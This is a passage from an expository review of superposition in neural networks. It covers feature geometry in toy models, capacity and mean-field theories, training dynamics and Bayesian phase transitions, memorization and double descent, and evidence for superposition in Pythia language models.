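The directions learned for the months at m = 1,000 again formed a circle. In the text, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the months in the data already gives a circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of their directions were orthogonal, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

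The directions for seasonal words lined up with those for the months they occur with. When the input contained only "Christmas", the network returned about 0.2 for that word instead of 1. Words such as "December" added much of the missing value when they were also present. If all twelve months appeared in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" nearly canceled, so the network did not falsely detect "Christmas" in a list of months.

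"Beatles" depended on its context even more. It and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 on new passages, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. For both "Beatles" and "Christmas", the other words improved the reading in 81% of the passages containing the word. When the usual context appeared without the word itself, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. That bias also makes the network read the word poorly in an unusual context.

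In a model with m = 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, using 0.5 as the threshold for recovery. Most of the recovered words therefore needed the nonlinear decoder. The 522 were the most frequent words, and some of them may qualify only because each has nearly its own dimension. Such words are easy to read linearly, and the definition requires only some nonzero overlap.

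Width affected groups of words differently. The months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that correlated features become orthogonal when there are enough dimensions and otherwise share directions.

A word can have a meaningful position even if the network represents it poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed sensible clusters. At m = 200, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could reconstruct many of them only partially. For a rare word, the network may have stored little more than the kind of passage in which the word occurs.

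The researchers also found clusters and circles when they used a second collection of web text, and in a small transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in its input. They did not derive a general rule for when each mechanism dominates, and their main networks use the same weights for encoding and decoding.

### Circles that do not come from correlations

Circles can also form when no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and another to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once in the data, but the numbers still formed circles and the cities formed a map.

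Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "December", is present. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a city's latitude. Two such quantities are enough to produce a map, and the sine and cosine of an angle are enough to produce a circle, whether or not the layer has more features than dimensions.

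The researchers tested this on the city network. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. They then kept only the directions that carried the coordinates and replaced everything else, over 90% of the dimensions, with its average. In a separate test, they removed those directions and kept the rest.

| Test accuracy | Cities | Addition |
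|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks therefore relied on the quantities themselves. Researchers have found several circles and maps in real networks, but these shapes alone do not establish superposition. Researchers also have to check whether the arrangement follows how often the features occur together.

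### How far the shapes depend on the loss

Scherlis and colleagues found a different geometry in a network with quadratic activations. The network had to compute a single number, the weighted sum of its squared inputs, instead of reconstructing every input. All the features formed one large block, except those that the network dropped or gave a dedicated dimension. This model's loss penalizes negative and positive overlaps equally, so antipodal pairs lose the advantage that the ReLU gives them.

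Scherlis and colleagues attributed the difference to the lengths of the directions. In one large block, capacity can be divided between features in any proportion, but the capacities then fix the relative lengths. The lengths that minimize the quadratic loss already satisfy this restriction. The ReLU output model seems to benefit from more freedom in the lengths, which small blocks provide because each can be scaled independently. Small blocks are also easier to interpret, because one can choose orthogonal axes that each mix only a few features, whereas every axis in a large block mixes many.

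Even the ReLU output model does not always spread its features apart. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) describes a version without biases trained on two tasks. When the network had to reconstruct sparse inputs, the feature directions became as dissimilar as possible. When it had to report how similar two points on a circle or a line were, the similarity of their directions depended on the distance between the points. Points more than a certain distance apart had directions with negative inner products, which the ReLU set to zero.

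Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the shapes in replications that included the experiment with equal features. Elhage and colleagues still wrote that parts of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less certain that the polytopes would. Shi and colleagues advise interpreting any observed shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features, because the arrangement changes with both.

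## What can be proved about the toy models?

Researchers have solved the ReLU output model exactly in very small cases, such as two equally important features in one dimension. In larger models, the loss depends on which features are active together and on the sign of every overlap, which makes it very hard to minimize by hand. Most theories therefore use a simpler loss, make assumptions about the weights, or approximate interference as random noise.

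### Dividing capacity between features

Scherlis and colleagues treated superposition as the problem of dividing a fixed budget. Each feature's capacity C_i, which equals its dimensionality D_i, lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. Suppose that more capacity never increases the loss, and that some weight matrix achieves every division within these limits. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. There is therefore a common rate g such that:

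- for a feature that shares dimensions, a little more capacity reduces the loss at exactly the rate g;
- for a feature with a dedicated dimension, the rate is still at least g when its capacity reaches 1;
- for a dropped feature, even the first bit of capacity reduces the loss at a rate of at most g.

Features share dimensions when capacity has diminishing returns. If the returns increase instead, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than splitting that dimension among several, so every feature has a capacity of 0 or 1.

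To find out which case applies, one needs the loss as a function of the capacities. Scherlis and colleagues calculated it for their quadratic network, which has to compute v_1 x_1² + ... + v_n x_n² and outputs ‖Wx‖² + b. The coefficient v_i plays the role of importance. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

L = (κ − 1) × the sum over i of (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 × the sum over i ≠ j of (W_i · W_j)²

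Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴. It is large for distributions with heavy tails, where much of the variation comes from rare, large values. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

For two features with v_1 = v_2 = 1 and one dimension, dropping x_2 gives a loss of κ − 1. If the features share the dimension equally, their best squared length is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing is better exactly when κ is greater than 3.

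Heavy tails favor sharing because they increase the error from dropping a feature without increasing the interference. When the features share a dimension, the squared output contains an unwanted multiple of x_1 x_2. This product always has variance 1, because a rare large value of one feature usually coincides with a small value of the other. The error from dropping x_2 is the variance of x_2², which is κ − 1 and grows as the tails get heavier.

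Sparsity is one source of heavy tails. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread uniformly around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

The same threshold holds for any n and m. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, an optimal network gives dedicated dimensions to the m features with the largest coefficients and drops the rest. Above 3, features with coefficients between 2t/(κ − 1) and t share dimensions, where t = √(g/2). The table applies the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues to six features in three dimensions. Five of the features have coefficient 1, and the sixth has coefficient V.

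| Activation probability p | Kurtosis | Sixth feature dropped when V is below | Sixth feature dedicated when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

When the kurtosis is 3 and the coefficients are equal, the loss is exactly twice the bracketed term in the linear model's loss. Both models therefore have the same ties, in which sharing a dimension gives the same loss as dropping a feature.

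Scherlis and colleagues also trained their network and the ReLU output model with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations (GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU). In both models, when inputs were only mildly sparse, a feature jumped from being dropped to having its own dimension. At higher sparsity, there was a range in which features shared dimensions. Capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 across this range in their network, but stayed near 1/2 over a large region in the ReLU output model, presumably because of antipodal pairs.

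The models also differ in how they represent very important features. With six features in three dimensions, the quadratic network always dedicates a dimension to a feature whose coefficient is at least 2.5 times the others'. In the ReLU output model, a feature could share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic loss, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying it to other models without checking their assumptions. For example, the usual inputs of the ReLU output model are never negative, so their mean is not zero.

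### What eigenvalues add to pairwise overlaps

Groups of features that share a subspace can be hard to see in W^T W, so Ivanov and colleagues recovered them from the eigenspaces of WW^T, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenspace is a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor, called the eigenvalue λ_e.

For each feature, let q_ie be the fraction of its squared length that lies in eigenspace e. Ivanov and colleagues call the list of these fractions, together with the eigenvalues, the feature's spectral measure. It determines the dimensionality:

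D_i = ‖W_i‖² / (the sum over e of q_ie λ_e)

The denominator is the average eigenvalue that feature i encounters. This formula leads to a short proof of the capacity limit:

1. The reciprocal of an average is never greater than the average of the reciprocals, so D_i is at most the sum over e of q_ie ‖W_i‖²/λ_e.
2. Within one eigenspace, the squared lengths of all the features add up to λ_e times its number of dimensions. Adding the bounds for all features therefore gives the total number of dimensions in use, which is at most m.
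3. The total can reach m only if step 1 is an equality for every feature, which requires each feature to lie in a single eigenspace.

For example, a feature of length 1 split equally between eigenspaces with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2 has a dimensionality of 1/1.75 ≈ 0.571. The bound in step 1 is 0.583, so the split wastes some capacity.

Ivanov and colleagues call the condition in step 3 spectral localization. Within an eigenspace, WW^T stretches every direction equally, so the features there form a tight frame. The researchers then classified the possible arrangements using association schemes, a combinatorial tool for describing symmetric relations between pairs of objects. Their classification covers the simplices, polygons and antiprisms found in earlier work.

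These results depend on the capacities adding up to the full m dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues observed this in toy models but did not derive it from the ReLU loss. Eigenvalues alone also cannot determine the ReLU loss, because they ignore the signs of overlaps, which affect the ReLU's output. For example, four directions in a plane can form two antipodal pairs, or they can point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Both arrangements have two eigenvalues of 2 and give every feature a dimensionality of 1/2. When a single feature is active, the pairs cause no error after the ReLU, but the other arrangement produces false readings of up to 0.71 times the feature's value.

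### Which arrangements a ReLU layer can decode

Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the ReLU and the bias, but their decoder only has to identify which on/off features are active. This leads to an exact test of whether the decoder can identify every set of up to k active features. With directions of length 1, a suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature i,

(the sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 strongest negative overlaps) < 1

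If feature i is off, k other features can raise its reading by the first sum. If it is on, k − 1 others can lower its reading from 1 by the second sum. A threshold can separate the two cases only when the two sums add up to less than 1. This test only requires sorting each feature's overlaps, whereas restricted isometry, the usual condition in compressed sensing, is hard to verify for a given matrix. Applying the test to the shapes from trained models gives the following limits.

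| Arrangement | Largest number of active features that the decoder always identifies |
|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 |
| Pentagon | 1 |
| Square antiprism | 1 |

Antipodal pairs are among the worst arrangements by this measure, yet trained models use them over a wide range of sparsity. This is because training minimizes average error, and two opposite features are rarely active together.

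For an equiangular tight frame with coherence μ and more than m + 1 features, the limit is exactly ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋, which means rounding 1/μ up, halving it, and rounding down. This agrees with the limit of 3 in the earlier example of 50 features in 25 dimensions. For random Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with at least 90% probability, the limit is between order √(m/log n) and order √m.

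Their main theorem about typical inputs also gives a bias that works. When the directions have length 1 and sum to zero, this bias is −1/2 + p for every feature. This resembles the small, nearly equal negative biases that other researchers have found in trained models with many rare features.

The guarantee is conservative at moderate sizes. For n = 4,096 and m = 512, it would cover an average of only about 1.2 active features at a 1% failure rate, even if all the overlaps were as small as the Welch bound allows. The earlier estimate of random interference suggested that a threshold would also work well with four active features.

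These theorems show that low-coherence tight frames with negative biases let the decoder identify the active features. They do not prove that these weights, or any arrangement found by training, minimize the squared error.

### Treating interference as random noise

Physicists often use mean-field theory to simplify systems with many interacting parts, replacing the individual interactions with their typical combined effect. Guo and colleagues used it to approximate the original squared error when there are many equally important features. They assumed that r of the n features have directions of the same length and the others have no direction, then chose r, the length and the bias to minimize the loss. The fraction r/n is their order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases: it is below 1 when the network drops some features and equals 1 when it represents them all.

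Here is a sketch of the calculation for a network that represents every feature. Let k be the average number of active features, and let an active feature's value have mean square q and variance s².

1. The squared overlap between two directions averages about 1/m when n is much larger than m. Interference on one feature is then roughly Gaussian, with variance kq/m.
2. There are about n/k inactive features for each active one. To remove most of the false readings, the negative bias must be about √(2 ln(n/k)) times the standard deviation of the interference.
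3. The bias also lowers the readings of active features. Longer directions can compensate for this on average, but one adjustment cannot correct both small and large values. The remaining squared error is about 2s²k ln(n/k)/m per active feature.

Dropping a feature adds about q to the loss each time the feature is active. The values in this model range uniformly from 0 to 2, so q = 4/3 and s² = 1/3. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, representing a feature and dropping it add the same loss when the width m is about 132. At m = 1,000, representing a feature adds about 13% as much loss as dropping it. These figures are rough because the formula becomes accurate only when 1 ≪ k ≪ m ≪ n.

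Guo and colleagues compared the fuller approximation with networks trained on 10,000 features. The approximation closely matched both the fraction of features represented and the loss. Once every feature had a direction, it slightly overestimated the loss, because a Gaussian distribution has too many large values and so lets too much interference through the ReLU.

The theory is less accurate when some features are more frequent than others. In the limit of large networks, it predicts that only the average frequency matters, but the trained networks had a lower loss when frequencies were unequal. To explain this, Guo and colleagues allowed the number of dimensions per feature to vary and calculated the effect of small differences in frequency. Giving frequent features more space reduced the interference on them, so these features needed shorter directions and less negative biases.

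Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger had earlier found that the loss grows with k in the same way, by assuming that the solution treats all features alike. This assumption fails for networks narrow enough to drop some features.

### Superposition over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a state vector h, so its state has to hold past features as well as current ones. If the update is linear, then

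h_t = A h_(t−1) + W x_t

A feature that appeared *a* steps ago now lies along A^a W_i, because the network has applied A to it *a* times. Storing n features over T steps therefore takes nT directions, and even a single feature can interfere with its own earlier occurrences.

For example, suppose one feature enters a two-dimensional state, and at each step A rotates the state by 120 degrees and multiplies its length by ρ. Values from the current step and the two before it lie along three directions 120 degrees apart. A value from three steps ago lies along the same direction as a new one. If ρ = 1, the network cannot distinguish them. If ρ = 1/2, the value from three steps ago has shrunk to 1/8 of its original size, but the value from two steps ago, which the network may still need, has also shrunk to 1/4.

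Frady and colleagues analyzed this kind of forgetting in networks with random weights, where it makes recent items easier to recover than old ones. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* studies networks trained to reproduce a sequence of inputs after a delay, and its theory covers linear updates like the one above. The trained networks behave as if they were linear when inputs are dense, and use an "interference-free space" when inputs are sparse. A phase transition in the angles between features separates the two regimes. The spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue, ρ in the example) also decreases, which makes old inputs fade faster. The paper reports that these findings extend to nonlinear recurrent networks.

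The ReLU output model has a comparable interference-free region, which consists of the directions at least 90 degrees from the active feature's direction. In a recurrent network, features from several time steps compete for this region.

### What remains unsolved in the original model

Tight frames have a similar role across the theories. They use all the available capacity, and the mean-field calculation assumes that the represented features have the average squared overlap of a tight frame. The theories also give similar widths. In the mean-field theory, representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of order k log(n/k), close to the k log n that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found sufficient for identifying typical sets of active features.

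The two models differ in how features begin to share dimensions. Capacity varies smoothly in the quadratic network, whereas in the ReLU output model it has plateaus and the features form small geometric shapes. The capacity rule might still apply to the ReLU output model, but nobody can use it to predict the allocation without knowing how that model's loss depends on capacity.

For general n and m, these theories do not identify the weights that minimize the ReLU loss or prove that the best weights use the full capacity. They also do not establish whether the polytopes seen in smaller models persist in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues found distinct polytopes with 400 features in 30 dimensions. The mean-field theory ignores such shapes and still reproduces the loss with 10,000 features, but a Gaussian approximation could predict the loss fairly well even if the shapes remained.

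## How does superposition develop during training, and when are training examples stored instead?

The theories of the toy models compare finished sets of weights. Training starts from small random weights and changes them step by step, so it may pass through several arrangements and stop before reaching the best one. The outcome also depends on the amount of data. The toy models described so far were trained on new examples at every step, but a network trained on a small, fixed dataset can store the examples instead of their features.

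### Jumps between arrangements

Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature during training in a model where all features ended up in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped between values and swapped places along the way. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. (*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) instead studies smooth power-law learning curves.)

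The linear model shows why training can stall and then speed up. Suppose it is learning one combination of features with variance v, and s is the strength with which it represents that combination. The loss is v(1 − s²)², and gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to

v s (1 − s²)

This rate is close to zero when s is small. The loss falls by only 2% as s grows from 0.01 to 0.1. Over the next equally long stretch of training, s reaches 0.71 and the loss falls to a quarter of its starting value. There is a saddle point at s = 0, where the gradient is zero even though the loss can still fall in some direction. Linear networks often move from one saddle point to the next, learning combinations with a large variance first.

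This order helps explain a run in which Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two correlated triples of features (n = 6, m = 3). When features are rare, the scaled sum of a triple has a variance of about 5p/6, ten times the p/12 variance of a difference between two of its features. A linear model therefore learns the two sums first, which gives the features within each triple the same direction.

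The ReLU network also began with a linear solution resembling PCA. This is probably because an unrepresented feature has a positive bias, equal to its average value. While the weights are small, the readings stay near these biases, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The network then went through several stages, each visible in the loss curve, and its features ended up arranged as an octahedron. Each pair of opposite vertices held one feature from each triple, so features that always occur together were orthogonal.

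Some other runs moved directly into an antiprism, with two triangles turned relative to each other, and others formed antipodal pairs early. Elhage and colleagues thought the route a run took depended on which arrangement was closest when the preceding stage ended.

### Why training gets stuck

Networks with two hidden dimensions are particularly hard to train. In a plane, a feature's vector can move past its neighbor only by passing through the neighbor's direction, where the two interfere most, or by shrinking to zero. A third dimension lets it go around, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks with even three dimensions were much easier to train. For a related network with five neurons, they trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss.

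Wider networks can train more consistently. In a model with 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, Guo and colleagues found that the loss leveled off and longer training did not change the results. After repeating several settings with ten random starts, they used a single start for most of their experiments. This consistency suggests that the difficulties of training with two dimensions are a poor guide to wide layers, though it does not prove that training found the best weights.

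Even when a network has enough room for every feature, random initialization can assign several features to the same neuron, and training can preserve this arrangement, as Shi and colleagues describe.

### Loss and complexity

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues investigated the intermediate stages by studying six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. This let them write an exact formula for the loss and look for critical points, which are weights where the gradient is zero.

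Several regular polygons are critical points. In a pentagon, for example, five features have evenly spaced directions and the network drops the sixth. The dropped feature can have a negative bias, so its reading is always zero, or a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value.

| Arrangement | Reading of the dropped feature | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
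| Pentagon | 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | No dropped feature | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The learning coefficient λ measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A solution with a low λ therefore has many nearby weight settings that work almost as well.

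With a single weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable values span a length of 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Adding a second weight that has no effect leaves λ at 1/2. If the loss is instead w_1² + w_2², the second weight must also be exact, and the acceptable region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In these simple cases, λ is half the number of parameters that must be exact.

The same count works for the polygons in the table. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters. Rotating all the directions together does not change the loss, which leaves 17 parameters to fix in the hexagon, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 parameters, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

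Bayesian learning uses both loss and complexity to compare these solutions. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it according to how well the weights fit T training examples. A region of weights can receive a high probability because it fits the data well or because it is large. The free energy of a region, which is lower when the region is more probable, is approximately

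T L + λ ln T + a constant

where L is the region's lowest loss, suitably scaled. The hexagon has a lower loss than the first pentagon, but its λ is higher by 3/2. When T increases from 100 to 1,000, the advantage from the lower loss grows tenfold, while the penalty for complexity grows by only half. Bayesian learning therefore favors the pentagon with little data and the hexagon with more.

Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should happen at about 600 examples. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, it happened between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples, they could not classify the samples reliably enough to test the formula.

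### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian order?

Chen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level near the polygons and related critical points, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated learning coefficient rose with each drop. In one sequence, the network moved from two antipodal pairs to the pentagon, then switched from reconstructing the dropped feature as zero to reconstructing it as its average.

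The increase in complexity is more informative than the fall in loss, because gradient descent is designed to reduce loss. The researchers started these runs near a four-sided arrangement to make the transitions easier to see. Another 400 runs, starting from weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples, also had plateaus at the known critical points. The estimated learning coefficients of some very flat solutions were negative, which the true coefficients cannot be, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful.

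Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever gradient descent moves from one arrangement to another, Bayesian learning makes the same transition at some amount of data. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the observed transitions and was inconclusive for those two.

The reverse does not hold. Bayesian learning moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, but gradient descent was never observed to do so. The first pentagon's low complexity suggests one reason. If the dropped feature's bias is negative enough and its vector is short enough, small changes to them don't affect the loss. Their gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot bring the feature back, even though the hexagon has a lower loss. Bayesian learning compares whole regions of parameter space, so it doesn't need a downhill path between them.

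A later test of the connection was inconclusive. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. In 60 runs of the toy model, the fitted slope had the opposite sign from the predicted one, and using a different method to detect transitions reversed the sign. The prediction also used the difference in free energy between the two states, whereas in chemistry, where the idea comes from, a reaction's speed depends on the energy barrier between the states. Lakkapragada left estimating such barriers to future work.

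*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the hypothesis to networks trained by reward and predicts similar plateaus and sudden drops. But how generally the Bayesian theory applies to gradient descent is still "a central open question" (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

### Storing examples instead of features

When the training set is small, the toy model can reduce its loss by memorizing examples instead of learning the features that occur in many of them. Henighan, Carter and colleagues tested this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using n = 10,000 equally important features and m = 2 hidden dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so an example had about ten active features. They scaled every example to length 1 and trained the ReLU output model on the same T examples for 50,000 steps.

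Individual examples are well suited to superposition. Each one acts like a feature that is active on only one input in the training set, and two examples never occur at once. If the examples are orthogonal, a plane can in principle hold any number of them:

1. Since feature values are never negative, orthogonal examples have no active features in common. Each feature therefore belongs to at most one example.
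2. Place the examples' hidden vectors h_1, ..., h_T at the corners of a regular polygon. Give each feature the direction of its example's hidden vector, multiplied by the feature's value in that example.
3. When the input is example i, a feature belonging to example j now has a reading of h_i · h_j times its stored value. Give the feature a bias of −c times that value.
4. The output is exact if ‖h_i‖² − c = 1 and h_i · h_j is at most c for every other example. The smallest polygon that meets both conditions has

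‖h_i‖² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

For five examples, the squared length is 1.447 and c is 0.447, the same as for the pentagon of features with its interference removed. In that pentagon, an active feature was read correctly only when its value was 1. A stored example always appears at the same strength, so the bias can be exactly right.

The construction requires high precision and weights that grow with the number of examples. Their squared length is about 507 for 100 examples and 51,000 for 1,000. The researchers trained with weight decay, which penalizes such large weights.

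When the training set was small, the trained networks' feature directions looked scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed regular polygons. With a large training set, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. Most examples contained at most one of those five, so their hidden vectors also traced a pentagon.

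To compare the two strategies, Henighan and colleagues also calculated a dimensionality for each training example, using its hidden vector in place of a feature direction:

‖h_i‖² / (the sum over all examples j of (ĥ_i · h_j)²)

where ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length 1. For a regular polygon of T examples, this equals 2/T. The measured values followed this formula for small datasets, while the dimensionalities of the features were small. For large datasets, five features had much higher dimensionalities than everything else. They were still notably below the 2/5 of an ideal pentagon, probably because the small overlaps with thousands of other features added up to a significant amount.

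### Double descent

Memorization is a problem when a network has to handle new inputs. Classical theory predicted that as a model's capacity grows, its error on new data first falls because it learns real patterns, then rises because it fits the peculiarities of its training set. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how modern networks often depart from this curve. Once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, making it still larger can reduce its error on new data again. This is called double descent, and *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) examines its causes.

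Adding training data while keeping the model the same can also make the test error worse before improving it. In Henighan and colleagues' toy model, the test loss rose at dataset sizes between those where networks stored examples and those where they stored features. The researchers averaged the results of four networks trained on different datasets at each size to check that the rise was not due to one unusual dataset.

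The improvement after this rise was small in two dimensions. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Five of the 10,000 features account for only about 0.05% of an example's squared length on average, so recovering those five perfectly would barely reduce the loss. A memorizing network can have a loss above 1 on a new input, because it can output features from old examples.

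Henighan and colleagues also found the effect at widths other than two dimensions. When they varied both the number of examples and the width, more data or a wider network increased the test loss over some ranges. Training gave more consistent results above three dimensions. The effect also depended on how long they trained and was strongest with little weight decay.

Two outside researchers replicated the results. Adam Jermyn found the same three ranges of dataset size, but with different boundaries. His networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original experiments, and their test loss rose as high as 5,000 rather than about 1.01. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancy. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made them less sparse. He again found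 double descent, including with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

Jermyn also tested what determines how much data a network needs before general features appear. Stronger weight decay did not change this amount, though it should have reduced it if weight decay ended memorization by limiting the size of the polygon. The amount did change with how often features were active, and general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the dataset. This pattern was less clear in wider networks.

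A network can also store a training example and represent general features at the same time. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network represented four general features and stored the repeated example where the fifth would normally have been.

### A correction to the middle range

At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern. This worried the researchers because it might have been a counterexample to the idea that networks store linear features in superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the disorder arose because training had failed to find a good solution.

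They retrained the model with a range of learning rates. The memorizing solution had the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, far beyond the original boundary. At that size, its loss curve crossed that of the solution with general features, as happens in the phase changes between arrangements of features.

Exact memorization stops working at about 1,000 examples, because each example then shares an active feature with about ten others (any two have about a 1% chance of sharing one). Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the better-trained networks increasingly stored clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones.

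The original networks had therefore learned general features when memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Some of the rise in test loss may have come from this poor training. The correction compared training losses and did not show how much of the rise remains in better-trained networks. However, the rise also appeared in wider networks, which are easier to train.

### Memorization in language models

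Henighan and colleagues wanted to understand how a language model might memorize passages of text. Giving each passage its own neuron would be inefficient, but superposition could let many passages share neurons, since only one would be present at a time. They called their results very preliminary and considered it an open question whether the same explanation holds in real models. Their training examples were random combinations of features with little in common, whereas passages of text share vocabulary, grammar and facts.

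Language models seem to go through a similar change from memorization to generalization. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT models by training them on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to generalize from. The models stored about 3.64 bits per parameter. Double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded this capacity. Models trained on real text memorized until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

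These measurements show how much a model memorizes, but not how its activations represent what it memorized. To test the explanation from the toy model, researchers would need to find directions that correspond to individual memorized passages, then check whether changing the activations along those directions affects the model's ability to reproduce the passages.

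## Do trained language and vision models use superposition?

Considerable evidence suggests that trained language and vision models use superposition. This evidence is less direct than in toy models because researchers have to infer the features from the activations, and superposition makes this difficult.

### What would count as evidence

Fully demonstrating superposition in a trained model would require showing that a layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, that the features' directions overlap, and that the network uses them. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so the hard parts are counting the features and testing whether the network uses them.

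Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations to an account that predicts the effects of new interventions. Three broader grades are enough to compare the experiments on superposition:

- **Representation.** The activations carry some information about the feature.
- **Recovery.** A stated decoder reads the feature accurately, or a method finds its direction.
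- **Causal use.** Changing the feature in the activations changes the network's output in the expected way.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding one does not prove that a model uses it. They appear when orthogonal feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons, and the loss function can also favor them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each determines the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise has to guess among three. Its average cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,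 and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing can separate A from B using that neuron alone. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

Some studies nevertheless treat shared neurons as superposition. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one neuron in a vision-language model that responds most to squares, circles and the color pink, and another that responds to circles, pentagons and the middle position. The test images varied in only 16 features and the analysis covered 1,000 neurons, so each of these features could have had its own neuron, although the model may well have many other features.

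### Word pairs in early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that take at most k neurons as input. The probes covered more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

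The clearest evidence for superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. Many individual neurons seemed to detect a compound almost perfectly when the researchers compared it only with other word pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

Combining neurons resolved the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and each also responded to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This can work because if each neuron fired for a random 1% of all other word pairs, all three would fire together for only about one pair in a million. The code in Hinton and colleagues' chapter, which represents more words than it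 has units, relies on the same effect.

Features that represent word pairs are also well suited to superposition because only one pair can end at a given token, so no two of these features are active at once.

This is evidence that the features can be recovered, using a simple sum that the next layer could compute. However, 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in these models, and the claim that features outnumber neurons is an inference from how many common phrases a language has. To support this inference, Gurnee and colleagues measured the weights and found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, which suppresses interference in toy models.

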